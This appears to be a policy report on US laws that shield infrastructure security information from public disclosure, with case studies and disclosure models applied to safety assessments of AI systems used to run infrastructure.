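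The law required DHS to build a channel for receiving this information, and in 2016 the department launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which computers exchange indicators in real time. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, reviews the service every two years. Its 2022 review found participation still rising in 2019 and 2020 but little improvement in the quality of the information, according to DHS OIG (2022). The 2024 review was harsher. Participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, as The Record reported, and the number of indicators had fallen by 93%. The inspector general blamed the lack of any strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, among other factors. The yearly figures come from the next review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

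| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The last column is misleading about companies' participation. Most of the fall in 2022 happened because one federal agency that had been supplying about 9 million indicators stopped. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and automatically passes on what its customers contribute. The platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been roughly 2 million.

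The column of other participants is more informative. It counts companies, state and local governments, foreign partners and industry sharing groups. Their number more than tripled in four years, then fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The law's protections were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the fall. They may have helped the rise, though the service was also new and free.

The law itself then became unreliable. Its ten-year term expired on September 30, 2025, just as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it when the shutdown ended in November, and has since renewed it only for short periods in funding bills. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked any longer renewal that lacks an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate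 stalemate* (2026). Two bills from Senator Gary Peters would extend the law to 2035, one of them with retroactive protection for the weeks when it had lapsed. In early November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to put an extension to 2035 into the annual defense bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Unless Congress acts, the law will lapse again when the current stopgap ends on December 11, 2026.

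Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing after the legal protection lapsed, which suggests that the protection was not what made companies share. But this is one person's impression, and the alliance's members were already committed to sharing, so they are the companies least likely to stop. Daniel also thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. He wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

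### Weighing the explanations

Fear of release did discourage sharing. Cybersecurity officials at DHS told GAO that, without the 2002 Act, infrastructure owners would not have handed over one set of information that mattered to an investigation. FEMA's dam advice drew on a submission from a state that had refused to share it unprotected. In both cases, though, an official already wanted particular information and knew whom to ask, and the protection removed the last obstacle. When officials weren't asking for information, the same protection brought in only six submissions in three months.

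Fear of regulators is harder to test. Companies may doubt that an official can ignore what a PCII submission reveals. The Congressional Research Service lists regulatory penalties among the reasons companies stay quiet, along with bad publicity, falling share prices, trade secrets and competitors learning of a weakness. It suggests that such motives played a part in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut a major fuel pipeline to the eastern United States. Four days later, CISA's acting director told a Senate committee that the company had not promptly reported the attack or shared technical details with the agency, which might have used them to protect others. PCII was available to Colonial throughout. Fear of publicity does not explain the missing technical details very convincingly, since the shutdown was national news by then.

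The explanation that best fits the evidence is that companies got nothing in return for sharing. This explains why PCII started slowly, when DHS had no use for the documents, and why automated sharing declined even though the law had not changed. When information did arrive in volume, someone other than the operator did most of the work. PCII material came in through site visits and federal programs that had a use for it, and most of the 2024 indicators came from a platform whose customers had to do nothing extra. An operator deciding on its own whether to report a weakness to the federal government has to spend staff time and accept some legal risk, usually for nothing in return.

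Operators may also have had a better way to share information. Many sectors have an information sharing and analysis center, where companies exchange warnings with one another and with the government. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, runs the one for electricity. That center manages an Energy Department program for sharing threat information in real time, and the participating utilities serve over 75% of customers in the continental United States, according to Industrial Cyber's *New CRS report delivers overview of critical infrastructure security and resilience*. The figure counts customers, so many small utilities could be missing from it. Even so, this coverage is much better than that of automated sharing, which had at most 252 participants from outside the federal government. Members of a sector center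 get warnings from people who run the same equipment, a benefit that DHS struggled to offer. The utilities also joined even though the center's parent body can penalize them, which is the opposite of what fear of regulators would predict. However, the center keeps its work separate from enforcement.

Sector centers have not solved the problem, however. GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, two of them sector centers, what hindered the sharing of threat information (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2023). Nine of the 21 named limited voluntary sharing, while 13 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information, 13 a lack of money and staff, and 10 information that came too late. Respondents complained about what the government shares at least as often as they complained about companies withholding information.

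All this evidence is limited because it comes mostly from people who took part. For a 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants in automated sharing for their views. Ten replied, all private organizations, and they found the service useful. The survey did not cover the about 165 organizations that had left the service since 2020.

### The move to compulsory reporting

Since 1998, federal policy had treated regulation as a last resort for securing infrastructure, after partnership and market incentives. The Colonial attack weakened support for that approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, an official answered "Absolutely" when asked whether the administration would support extending incident reporting requirements to companies such as Colonial.

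Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. It will require operators covered by the final rule to report a significant cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If CISA suspects that an operator has failed to report, it can request the information, then subpoena it, and then refer the matter to the Justice Department for a civil suit. CISA cannot use these powers against state and local governments, so it could subpoena a private water company but not the hypothetical city utility.

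The Act requires companies to report and keeps the reports confidential under rules much like those for volunteered documents. The reports are exempt from FOIA and state records laws, and no one can sue a company for submitting one. A federal, state or local agency may not use a report to regulate or penalize the company, unless the agency lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. A company that waits for a subpoena loses much of this protection, because CISA can pass its answers to regulators and prosecutors, so companies have an incentive to report on time.

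The Act protects less material from lawsuits than the PCII rules do. The report and any document created solely to prepare it cannot be used as evidence in court, but the other side's lawyers can still obtain the engineers' ordinary logs and emails. DHS stated in 2016 that even the submitter's own copy of a PCII document is generally unavailable in civil litigation. Congress also tried to give companies something in return by requiring CISA to publish quarterly reports with anonymized findings.

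None of this binds companies yet. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. Later that year GAO reported that DHS had carried out 12 of the Act's 13 applicable requirements and planned to finish the last, the final rule, by the Act's deadline of October 2025. CISA missed that deadline. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The final text is not public. Industry had objected to the proposal's breadth, deadlines, record-keeping demands and overlap with other reporting rules, and it is unclear how much CISA changed in response, according to the law firm Wiley in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Anyone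 else who reports does so voluntarily and can ask for the PCII label.

The new duty also covers only part of what a safety assessment contains. It applies only to incidents in which someone interferes with a computer system without authority, and only after they have happened. If an intruder fed false readings to the water controller and disrupted treatment, a covered utility would probably have to report it. The utility would not have to report the near miss during the storm, which involved no intruder, or a failure caused by an AI system's own training.

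Congress had already imposed a different kind of requirement for assessments written before anything goes wrong. A 2018 law requires many water systems to assess the risks to their infrastructure and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. The Congressional Research Service explains that they do not have to submit the assessment, and that the certification requirement does not oblige them to show it to state or local governments. The agency therefore knows that the assessment exists but not what the utility found.

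## Did the programs block public scrutiny?

Opponents of the 2002 Act expected companies to use it to hide bad practice. Companies hardly used it at first, which prevented much of the predicted harm. Secrecy labels have still kept infrastructure information from the public in several documented cases, mostly under the transport and energy rules, which worried critics less at the time.

### The objections of 2002 and 2003

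Senator Patrick Leahy called the Act the most severe weakening of FOIA since its passage in 1966, according to *Homeland Security Act blocks unclassified information from public* (Daugherty, 2003), an article for a press freedom group. Steinzor, a University of Maryland law professor who had testified against the bill, gave the fullest criticism in *Democracy Dies Behind Closed Doors* (2003). She and other critics had three main complaints.

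One objection was that companies would in effect decide what to label. When a business claims that ordinary commercial information is confidential, a 1987 executive order requires the agency to ask the business for its reasons before any release, and a persistent requester can get government lawyers to check them. The 2002 Act has no such step. Steinzor expected DHS to lack the staff to check claims itself, so companies' claims would stand. She also thought the definitions were so loose that, read literally, they could cover a plant's cafeteria. OMB Watch, a nonprofit that monitored federal regulation, complained in 2004 that companies rather than DHS decided what qualified.

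The drafters could point to the Act's limited definitions and its good-faith requirement. DHS also added a review by its own staff, who rejected a few early submissions, so OMB Watch was wrong about who makes the final decision. But a submission with a weak claim to protection stays protected until that review, which has no deadline.

Critics also objected that regulators could not act on what a company revealed. Senator Carl Levin gave the example of a chemical company that tells DHS it is in danger of releasing a toxic gas. He said DHS could not use the information in court or even pass it to the Environmental Protection Agency. Tom Ridge, the nominee to run DHS, told Levin in January 2003 that the exemption's advocates had not meant to protect wrongdoers, and promised to help clarify the wording. The Act's exceptions for criminal cases and for independently obtained facts address part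 of Levin's complaint.

Supporters mainly responded that without protection the government would never receive the information, so regulators lost nothing by being unable to use it. Steinzor replied that this misjudges which companies would submit information. A company that quietly repairs a flaw has little reason to tell anyone, but one that cannot or will not repair it, and expects it to cause a disaster or leak to the press, has a strong reason to send DHS the incriminating document first. If she was right, the program would attract the documents most likely to come out anyway, and regulators would lose the ability to use them.

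The third complaint was about immunity from lawsuits. Supporters of immunity could cite a 1997 presidential commission, which heard that companies kept quiet about weaknesses because disclosure might harm their reputations, expose them to liability or help competitors. The commission suggested a FOIA exemption, according to a bibliography by Kelley, a Georgetown law librarian. Congress went further and barred direct use of submissions in civil suits. Steinzor argued that such a bar mainly helps companies that have done something wrong, because those that took reasonable care would usually win in court without it.

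She saw a way for courts to limit the damage. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court considered a similar bar on using highway safety reports in lawsuits. It held that the bar covered information compiled for the federal safety program, but not information that police had first compiled for their own investigations. By the same reasoning, only documents a company writes for DHS would be immune. The hypothetical water utility wrote its assessment for its own engineers, so a family made ill by the water could still use it. DHS's 2006 reading supports the opposite conclusion, because it covers copies the submitter keeps.

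Supporters also cited the threat of terrorism. In *The Freedom of Information Act Post-9/11*, Uhl (2003) reported that U.S. forces had found government reports and documents released under FOIA in the hands of al Qaeda groups in Afghanistan. Uhl accepted that this was frightening but thought existing exemptions allowed agencies to withhold sensitive records.

In March 2003, Leahy and Levin proposed a bill to fix the law. It would have protected only documents that no regulator had the power to demand, and would have removed the immunity, the criminal penalty for leaks and the override of state records laws. Congress did not pass it, and the clarification Ridge had promised was never added to the statute.

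### Bayer CropScience, 2008–2009

At about 10:30 p.m. on August 28, 2008, a vessel for treating chemical waste exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The two-and-a-half-ton vessel tore through the production unit. A tank about 80 feet away in another direction held almost seven tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Bayer was the last company in the United States to store MIC in large amounts.

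Some of the secrecy after the explosion had nothing to do with any federal program. That night, a guard told emergency dispatchers that he was only allowed to say there was an emergency. Officials told about 40,000 people to stay indoors without knowing what was burning, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009). Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, said in *Statement of William B. Buckner* that nobody had instructed the guard to withhold information. He agreed at the hearing that security rules had given the guard no reason to do so.

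The legal claims began in January 2009, during an investigation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that examines chemical accidents and publishes its findings. On January 15 its investigators asked plant employees how much MIC the company kept and whether it could use another technology. The only specific reason Bayer had given for seeking confidentiality, in an internal presentation dated two days earlier, was that the board might use the documents to recommend reducing or ending MIC storage.

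Some Bayer managers thought at first that they could refuse the board's questions under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which covers plants on navigable waterways and is one source of the SSI label. About a week later the company concluded that it had to answer but that the board might not be allowed to publish the answers. The Coast Guard, which administers the rules at such plants, gave this view some support. In an email exchange between Wey and Kiefer (2009), a commander told Bayer on January 29 that the process and inventory information it had mentioned should be considered SSI.

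In February, after the board announced a public meeting, Bayer claimed that about 2,000 pages it had already handed over were SSI. They included reports of near misses, reports of chemical releases and operators' training records. The board had completed about 55 major investigations without facing such a claim. Its chairman, John Bresland, told Congress that he and his staff could lose their jobs if they published something that turned out to be SSI. The board canceled the meeting, planned for March 19, while it studied the claims. The Federation of American Scientists (2009), which campaigned against excessive secrecy, thought the claims did not look well-founded.

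No court or agency had ordered the cancellation, and Bayer had not asked for it. The possibility of punishment was enough.

Bayer's lawyers were applying the SSI label broadly. On February 23 one of them wrote to the federal workplace safety regulator that its review for SSI "should be liberal". He wanted it to remove references to any equipment, piping or document that involved MIC or chlorine. A Coast Guard admiral who saw the letter at the House hearing on April 21 said that, from a quick look, its instructions matched none of the 16 categories of SSI.

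Buckner's written testimony for that hearing was unusually frank about the company's motives. He cited legitimate security concerns and doubts about the scope of the investigation, but also a wish to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to reduce the MIC stock. He conceded that the company's pursuit of SSI was "motivated, in part, by a desire to prevent that public debate". He also made the fairer point that security rules would have stopped Bayer from fully describing its safeguards, putting it at a disadvantage in any debate.

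The hearing also showed that the checks were weak. A company sorts its own documents into the 16 categories, and other agencies assume the label is right unless someone challenges it. The Coast Guard had not reviewed any of Bayer's marked documents. Bayer eventually sent them to outside lawyers, who judged that only 12% were SSI. A company could face a civil penalty for failing to protect SSI, but the admiral did not know of any penalty for labeling too much. Under these incentives, a cautious lawyer would overlabel even without wanting to hide anything.

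The law itself blocked very little in the end. The Coast Guard reviewed the board's public presentation and asked it to remove one item, the time of day when workers moved MIC within the plant. The board held its meeting on April 23, five weeks late. The dispute also disrupted the board's other work, because it had only 37 staff. The same team was investigating a fatal explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery, and Bresland said the refinery investigation had basically stopped.

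Bresland testified that operators had received too little training on a new computer control system they were using for the first time, and that staff regularly bypassed three safety interlocks during start-up. Bayer disputed the finding about training. Training records were among the documents it had marked as SSI. A safety assessment of an AI controller would contain much the same information, including how staff learned the system, when they overrode its safeguards, and what nearly went wrong.

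Congress responded within months. West Virginia's senators, Robert Byrd and John Rockefeller, sponsored a reform bill, recorded in LegiScan's *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act* (2009), and Congress included the reform in that October's DHS funding law, *111th Congress Public Law 83*. The law bars anyone from using the SSI label to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition or delay the release of information that does not need protection for transport security. Presidents had long set similar limits for classified information. The law set no penalty for overlabeling, and companies still apply the label first.

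At the hearing, Buckner refused to commit to eliminating the stockpile and would not immediately agree to an independent review. In August 2009, after sustained public attention, Bayer announced measures that included cutting its MIC inventory by about 80%, according to ISHN's *NAS completes study on toxic storage at Bayer CropScience*. The company had hoped to avoid this kind of pressure, which seems to have made the plant's neighbors safer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its full findings in January 2011 and summarized them in *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011).

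### Santa Clara County's map, 2006–2009

Santa Clara County, California, made the best-known attempt to use PCII against a records request. In 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, asked the county for its digital base map, a database of land parcels, streets and other features. The county would provide the map only for a large fee and under a license that limited its use. The coalition sued under the state's public records law, and a trial court ordered the map's release in 2007.

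The county appealed, arguing that the map was protected because the county had submitted it to DHS, and that publication would reveal the location of parts of the Hetch Hetchy system, which carries San Francisco's water. In February 2009 a California appeals court rejected both arguments in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court*. It held that the 2002 Act's ban on release by state and local governments applies to governments that receive PCII from federal officials, not to those that submit their own records. On security, the court noted that the county had already sold the map to other buyers, including private companies. The court also refused to let the county use copyright to restrict what requesters did with the map.

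The Act did not block release. The county had misread it, and the public waited more than two years for the answer. The ruling would help a resident who wanted the invented water assessment, because the city wrote that document and could not make its own copy secret by sending another to the federal government. A private water company's files would be different because state records laws usually do not cover them. The decision came from one state's intermediate court, so judges elsewhere need not follow it, though DHS's advice to submitters is consistent with it.

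### The names of utilities that broke grid security rules, 2019–2020

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) can fine utilities that break its cybersecurity standards for the grid. It files each penalty with FERC, the federal energy regulator. For about a decade the public versions of these filings left out the company's name. In January 2019, for example, NERC announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company for 127 violations. Customers could not tell whether their own utility had these serious security failings.

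People began filing FOIA requests with FERC for the names, and the commission released some of them. In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff jointly proposed a compromise. Each filing would have a public cover letter giving the company's name, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty. Everything else, including how the violations happened and how the company fixed them, would stay secret as CEII, the label for sensitive energy information.

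Many utilities objected that a list of violators would show attackers where to look. Supporters of publication answered that publicity would push companies to comply and that customers were entitled to know. In September 2020 the staff reversed their position, concluding that even limited details could help an attacker. They decided that NERC should file the whole notice as CEII and stop publishing the redacted versions, which left the public with less information than before the proposal.

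The secrecy in this case came from officials using their discretion. The law on CEII was the same in both years, and in 2019 the staff thought it allowed them to publish the names. The label was not clearly misapplied, since a utility's name next to a list of the standards it broke gives an attacker some information, although much less once the utility has fixed the problem. The 2020 policy does not distinguish between a utility that is still vulnerable and one that repaired its systems long ago. The five-year limit on CEII could eventually create that distinction.

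A similar policy for infrastructure AI would let a regulator punish a utility for an unsafe controller without its customers ever finding out.

### The TSA's labels on its own records

TSA decides what counts as sensitive security information (SSI) in aviation and also has a reputation to protect. In 2005 the GAO criticized the agency for lacking clear guidance on what qualifies as SSI and who may designate it, and for having no controls to ensure that staff applied the label consistently. These gaps make overuse easy but do not prove that it happened.

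In May 2014, Republican and Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform concluded that TSA had improperly labeled some information as Sensitive Security Information (SSI) to avoid releasing it. They also found that TSA officials had released information against the advice of the agency's own SSI office.

In January 2015, John Roth, the inspector general of DHS, published an audit of computer security at New York's Kennedy airport with passages blacked out at TSA's insistence. Roth objected in the report itself, writing that the passages described generic weaknesses common to most computer systems and that TSA had let similar details appear in earlier audits. He had appealed to the head of TSA, but the SSI office, which had marked the passages, answered instead and upheld the redactions.

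Roth's audit is the closest of these cases to an AI safety assessment, since it was an outside examination of computer systems that an infrastructure site depends on. According to Roth, TSA misapplied the label, and the limits Congress had enacted after the Bayer affair did not prevent it. The public could still see that something was missing because Roth was independent enough to complain. An operator's own engineers would rarely be able to complain in the same way.

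In *The People's Agent*, Shapiro and Steinzor (2006) accepted that some secrets are legitimate but argued that officials with no personal stake in disclosure should decide which ones. They mention an Army base in Maryland that removed street names from maps of its pollution, although any local gas station sold maps that showed them.

### How often has anyone abused PCII?

Documented abuse of PCII is very rare. Santa Clara County's failed claim is the main example, and there seems to be no public record of a company using the label to block a regulator, a lawsuit or a journalist. The eight case studies in Steinzor's 2003 paper, which range from faulty truck brakes to pension fraud, were all hypothetical.

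The lack of documented abuse is limited evidence of good behavior. Because submitters' identities are secret, outsiders cannot check who used the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) label or why. A regulator who dropped a case to avoid a dispute over a PCII document would have no reason to announce it. Bayer's conduct came to light because a House committee obtained more than 200,000 pages from the company and three federal agencies. Congress and the GAO may read PCII, but neither appears to have published a review that looked for abuse of the label.

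A better reason to believe that abuse has been uncommon is that PCII is a poor tool for hiding things from an investigator. If Bayer had sent its documents to DHS as PCII, the Chemical Safety Board would still have had the copies it obtained with its own powers, and could have discussed them in public. SSI served the company better because the label still applies when a document passes to anyone else the rule covers, including other agencies. A company that only wants to keep an assessment from the public can also leave it in its own files, which FOIA does not cover.

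Lawsuits are the exception, at least if courts accept DHS's broad reading of the Act. An operator that expected its AI system's failures to lead to lawsuits would therefore have more to gain from the PCII label than Bayer did.

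## When does withholding an assessment improve security?

The disputes over Bayer's documents, the names of penalized utilities and the Santa Clara map were mostly about who could apply a secrecy label. Whether the secrecy made an attack less likely is a separate question. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, developed a way to answer it that later writers on AI have borrowed. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gave much of the reasoning, and a 2004 article turned it into a general model.

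### Swire's two effects and four cases

Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system should withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Military people tend to believe the opposite, as in the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire thought each side was right under different conditions. Publishing a fact can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed. It can also help defenders by showing them how to fix the weakness or alerting those who did not know they had it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarizes Swire's 2004 article, combines these two effects into four cases. The examples in this table are invented.

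| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from infrastructure AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source | Low | High | A near miss during a storm, with no intruder involved, that other plants could learn from |
| Military | High | Low | The address and settings of the supplier's remote link to one plant |
| Information Sharing | High | High | A sensor fault that an intruder could exploit and that other buyers of the product also have |
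| Public Domain | Low | Low | The plant's street address |

The Open Source and Military cases are easy because disclosure substantially helps only one side. In the Public Domain case, disclosure has little effect on security, so the decision can rest on the ordinary reasons for openness. Information Sharing is the hard case because the information should reach some people and not others.

To explain what makes a fact useful to attackers, Swire imagined a homeowner who digs a pit on a garden path, puts a sharpened stake at the bottom and covers it with leaves. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it works less well if many come, if they survive and learn where it is, or if they tell their friends. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere. So the value of hiding a defense depends on how well it works the first time, how many attacks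 follow, what attackers learn from each one, whether they share it, and whether the defender can change the defense. Swire's 2004 article summarizes these factors as the "uniqueness" of the defense, meaning how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

Much of computer security has low uniqueness, meaning that attackers can try many times and learn from each attempt. A hacker can buy a copy of a popular program, break it, try again and post the result for everyone else. Attackers can also probe firewalls repeatedly with little effort, and the U.S. military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers when Swire wrote his draft. Keeping secret how such products work therefore delays attackers only briefly. Secrecy is more useful for passwords and keys, because learning one user's key doesn't help against the next user, and for hidden surveillance, because an intruder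 can walk past a camera without learning that it exists. Swire suggested that secrecy might also help protect the power grid. An attacker who had to knock out several control centers in the right order could not rehearse, and would learn how the centers depended on one another only during the real attack.

Secrecy protects some parts of an AI controller at a water plant better than others. If anyone can buy or rent the supplier's model, an attacker can privately test it with strange readings thousands of times, so hiding how it reacts achieves little. Hiding the layout of the plant's network works for longer, because an attacker can't practice on that network without risking discovery. For the same reason, an operator should keep secret how it detects faked sensor readings, even if it publishes almost everything else.

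The other half of the model concerns defenders. Armies know who their own people are and can order them to repair a weakness, so they gain little from publishing it. Publication does more good when many outsiders use the same technology, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. Infrastructure operators fall in between, because regulators know which companies run the water systems and could write to them privately, but the systems belong to thousands of separate owners.

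Some security practitioners disliked the model. A contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list called its physical analogies worthless and said that the paper had not proved its uniqueness principle. This seems too harsh, because most practitioners already believed the model's conclusion that hiding rarely works for long in software. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review on a security blog, was more favorable but called the model only "semi-mathematical", since it ranks each factor high or low without attaching numbers. This limits the model's usefulness, because an operator deciding whether to publish an assessment has to guess how much attackers would learn.

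### RAND's test of federal maps

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal agencies removed many maps and databases from public view. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the U.S. Geological Survey asked the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, how much such material helped attackers. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) summarizes the answer.

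The researchers first worked through imagined attacks on different kinds of sites to find out what information an attacker would need. They also searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs and offices that published geospatial information (information tied to places). From these they chose the 629 datasets that looked most sensitive. Finally, they searched more than 2,000 nonfederal websites to see what an attacker could get elsewhere.

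RAND initially found that 493 of the 629 datasets seemed to contain something an attacker might use. Its targeting experts narrowed these to 36, about 6% of the total, and found none that an attacker would need. Only four of the 36 were also hard to replace from other sources. Agencies had already withdrawn those four or put them behind passwords, along with 35 others that RAND rated as much less significant. One case study shows why so few were unique. A federal agency's website gave the location of an oil platform off California, but so did a county government and a commercial nautical chart, and a scuba-diving magazine had a picture of it.

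These percentages apply to maps, not AI safety assessments. The researchers distinguished between information for choosing a target, which is abundant, and information for planning an attack, which is scarce, such as the layout of equipment inside a facility, details of the security perimeter, and little-known choke points in the power grid. An assessment of infrastructure AI contains a good deal of the scarce kind, so the 6% is not evidence that publishing one is safe. The ratings were also one team's judgment of the data and methods of 2004.

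The study's method is easier to transfer than its numbers. The first step is to check whether the information would help an attacker, and the second is to check whether the attacker could get it elsewhere. Only information that is both useful and scarce goes on to the last step, which weighs the security gain from withholding it against the harm to the public. That step was the weakest, because no accepted study had estimated the value of public access. RAND also expected secrecy alone to achieve little, since an attacker who lacks information about one site can choose another site or a cruder method. It recommended secrecy as a supplement to physical protection.

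### The same reasoning applied to AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that bad actors could build their own copy and that defenders needed to study the model. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that lessons from disclosing software flaws might not apply to AI.

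"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out more detailed questions than Swire did about attackers and defenders. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It helps them most when they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. For defenders, it matters whether they already know about the problem, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how hard it would be to distribute.

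Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing such findings was normal in computer security, the researcher's field.

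Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that society can't patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They considered only security, and said that the wider benefits of publishing might still outweigh the harm. Infrastructure AI is a better candidate for openness in this respect, because its weaknesses are usually in a machine or its installation, which engineers can change, although the changes can take a long time.

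*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in commercial nuclear plants. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarize it, the answer depends on how likely it is that attackers already know, and on how well the government can use disclosure to get the weaknesses fixed. By that standard, publishing an assessment that nobody has the staff or money to act on does not help defenders.

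### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A utility's assessment records a fault in an AI controller that three other operators have also bought. An intruder could exploit the fault, and it can also cause an accident with no intruder involved. The utility estimates a 1% chance each year of an attack on its plant that would cost $50 million. Publishing the fault would raise that chance to 1.2%. The expected cost of publication is therefore:

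(1.2% − 1%) × $50 million = $100,000 a year

Each of the other three operators has a 2% yearly chance of losing $20 million in an accident caused by the same fault, which is an expected loss of $400,000 each. They do not know this. If they read about the fault and what they do in response removes half of the risk, the gain is:

3 × $400,000 × ½ = $600,000 a year

Publishing is better than silence by $500,000 a year. But suppose the fault is easier to exploit, and publishing would raise the chance of an attack to 5%. The cost is then 4% of $50 million, or $2 million, while the gain is still $600,000, so publishing is worse than silence by $1.4 million.

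The answer changes when publication raises the chance of an attack to 2.2%, because the extra 1.2 percentage points cost exactly $600,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare attack that precisely, so two careful assessors could put it at 2% and 3% and reach opposite conclusions about the same document.

Once the utility has repaired its own controller, publishing becomes the better choice again. A description of the old fault no longer shows attackers a way into its plant, so the chance of an attack there stays at 1% whether or not they read it, and the other operators can still gain $600,000. But attackers could turn to the three plants that still have the fault, so the safest order is to warn their operators, give them time to make repairs, and then publish.

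The utility could also warn only the three operators. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the warning leaks, and that a leak has the same effect as publication. The table shows the yearly gain or loss compared with telling no one.

| Invented situation | Publish | Tell only the three operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication raises the chance of an attack to 1.2% | +$500,000 | +$590,000 |
| Publication raises the chance of an attack to 5% | −$1.4 million | +$400,000 |
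| The utility has already fixed its own fault | +$600,000 | +$600,000 |

Private warning looks best, but this depends on the utility knowing everyone who has the product. Each operator that hears about the fault gains $200,000. In the first row, private warning's advantage is only $90,000, so publication would be better if the utility overlooked even one operator. In the second row, the advantage is $1.8 million, and the utility would have to overlook nine operators for publication to match it. Private warning is therefore best when the fault is dangerous and unrepaired, and the users are few, known and able to keep a secret. Once the fault is fixed, private warning has no security advantage over publication, which also reaches users the utility doesn't know about.

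In this example, the utility that publishes bears all the losses, and other companies get all the benefit. A utility that considered only its own interests would stay silent in every row, including the first, where silence is the worst choice. Swire expected such silence from companies with market power, and also from government agencies, which face no market test. He doubted that an early bill to shield volunteered security information from FOIA would give the makers of weak products enough reason to improve them. In a later article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarizes, he separated the security reasons for hiding something from the competitive ones. An AI supplier that cites security may be withholding an assessment for either kind of reason.

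### Weaknesses that take a long time to fix

By convention, people who find a software flaw publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, as the AI company Anthropic explains. The delay gives users time to update, but it assumes that somebody can write a patch and that users can install it within a few months.

Neither is certain for infrastructure AI. Thapa and colleagues point out that operators have to keep their systems running, get few opportunities for testing, and often depend on models that only the vendor can inspect or change. Some weaknesses also can't be patched in the usual sense. If a water controller has seen only two algal blooms in its training data, the remedy is more data, but the river may not have another bloom for years. Such a plant could stay in the second row of the table for a long time, and under a 90-day deadline its weakness would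 become public while it was still open to attack.

This is a good argument for keeping such a weakness from the general public for longer than software convention allows, but a poor one for keeping it from other operators. Even without a patch, they can tighten the limits on the dose, add an alarm, or have staff take over whenever a bloom begins. If the weakness lies in how the model works and no one expects to remove it, secrecy doesn't give anyone time to repair it, and the decision is whether to keep using the system. The people who drink the water have a strong claim to be told about that decision, even if they don't get the technical details.

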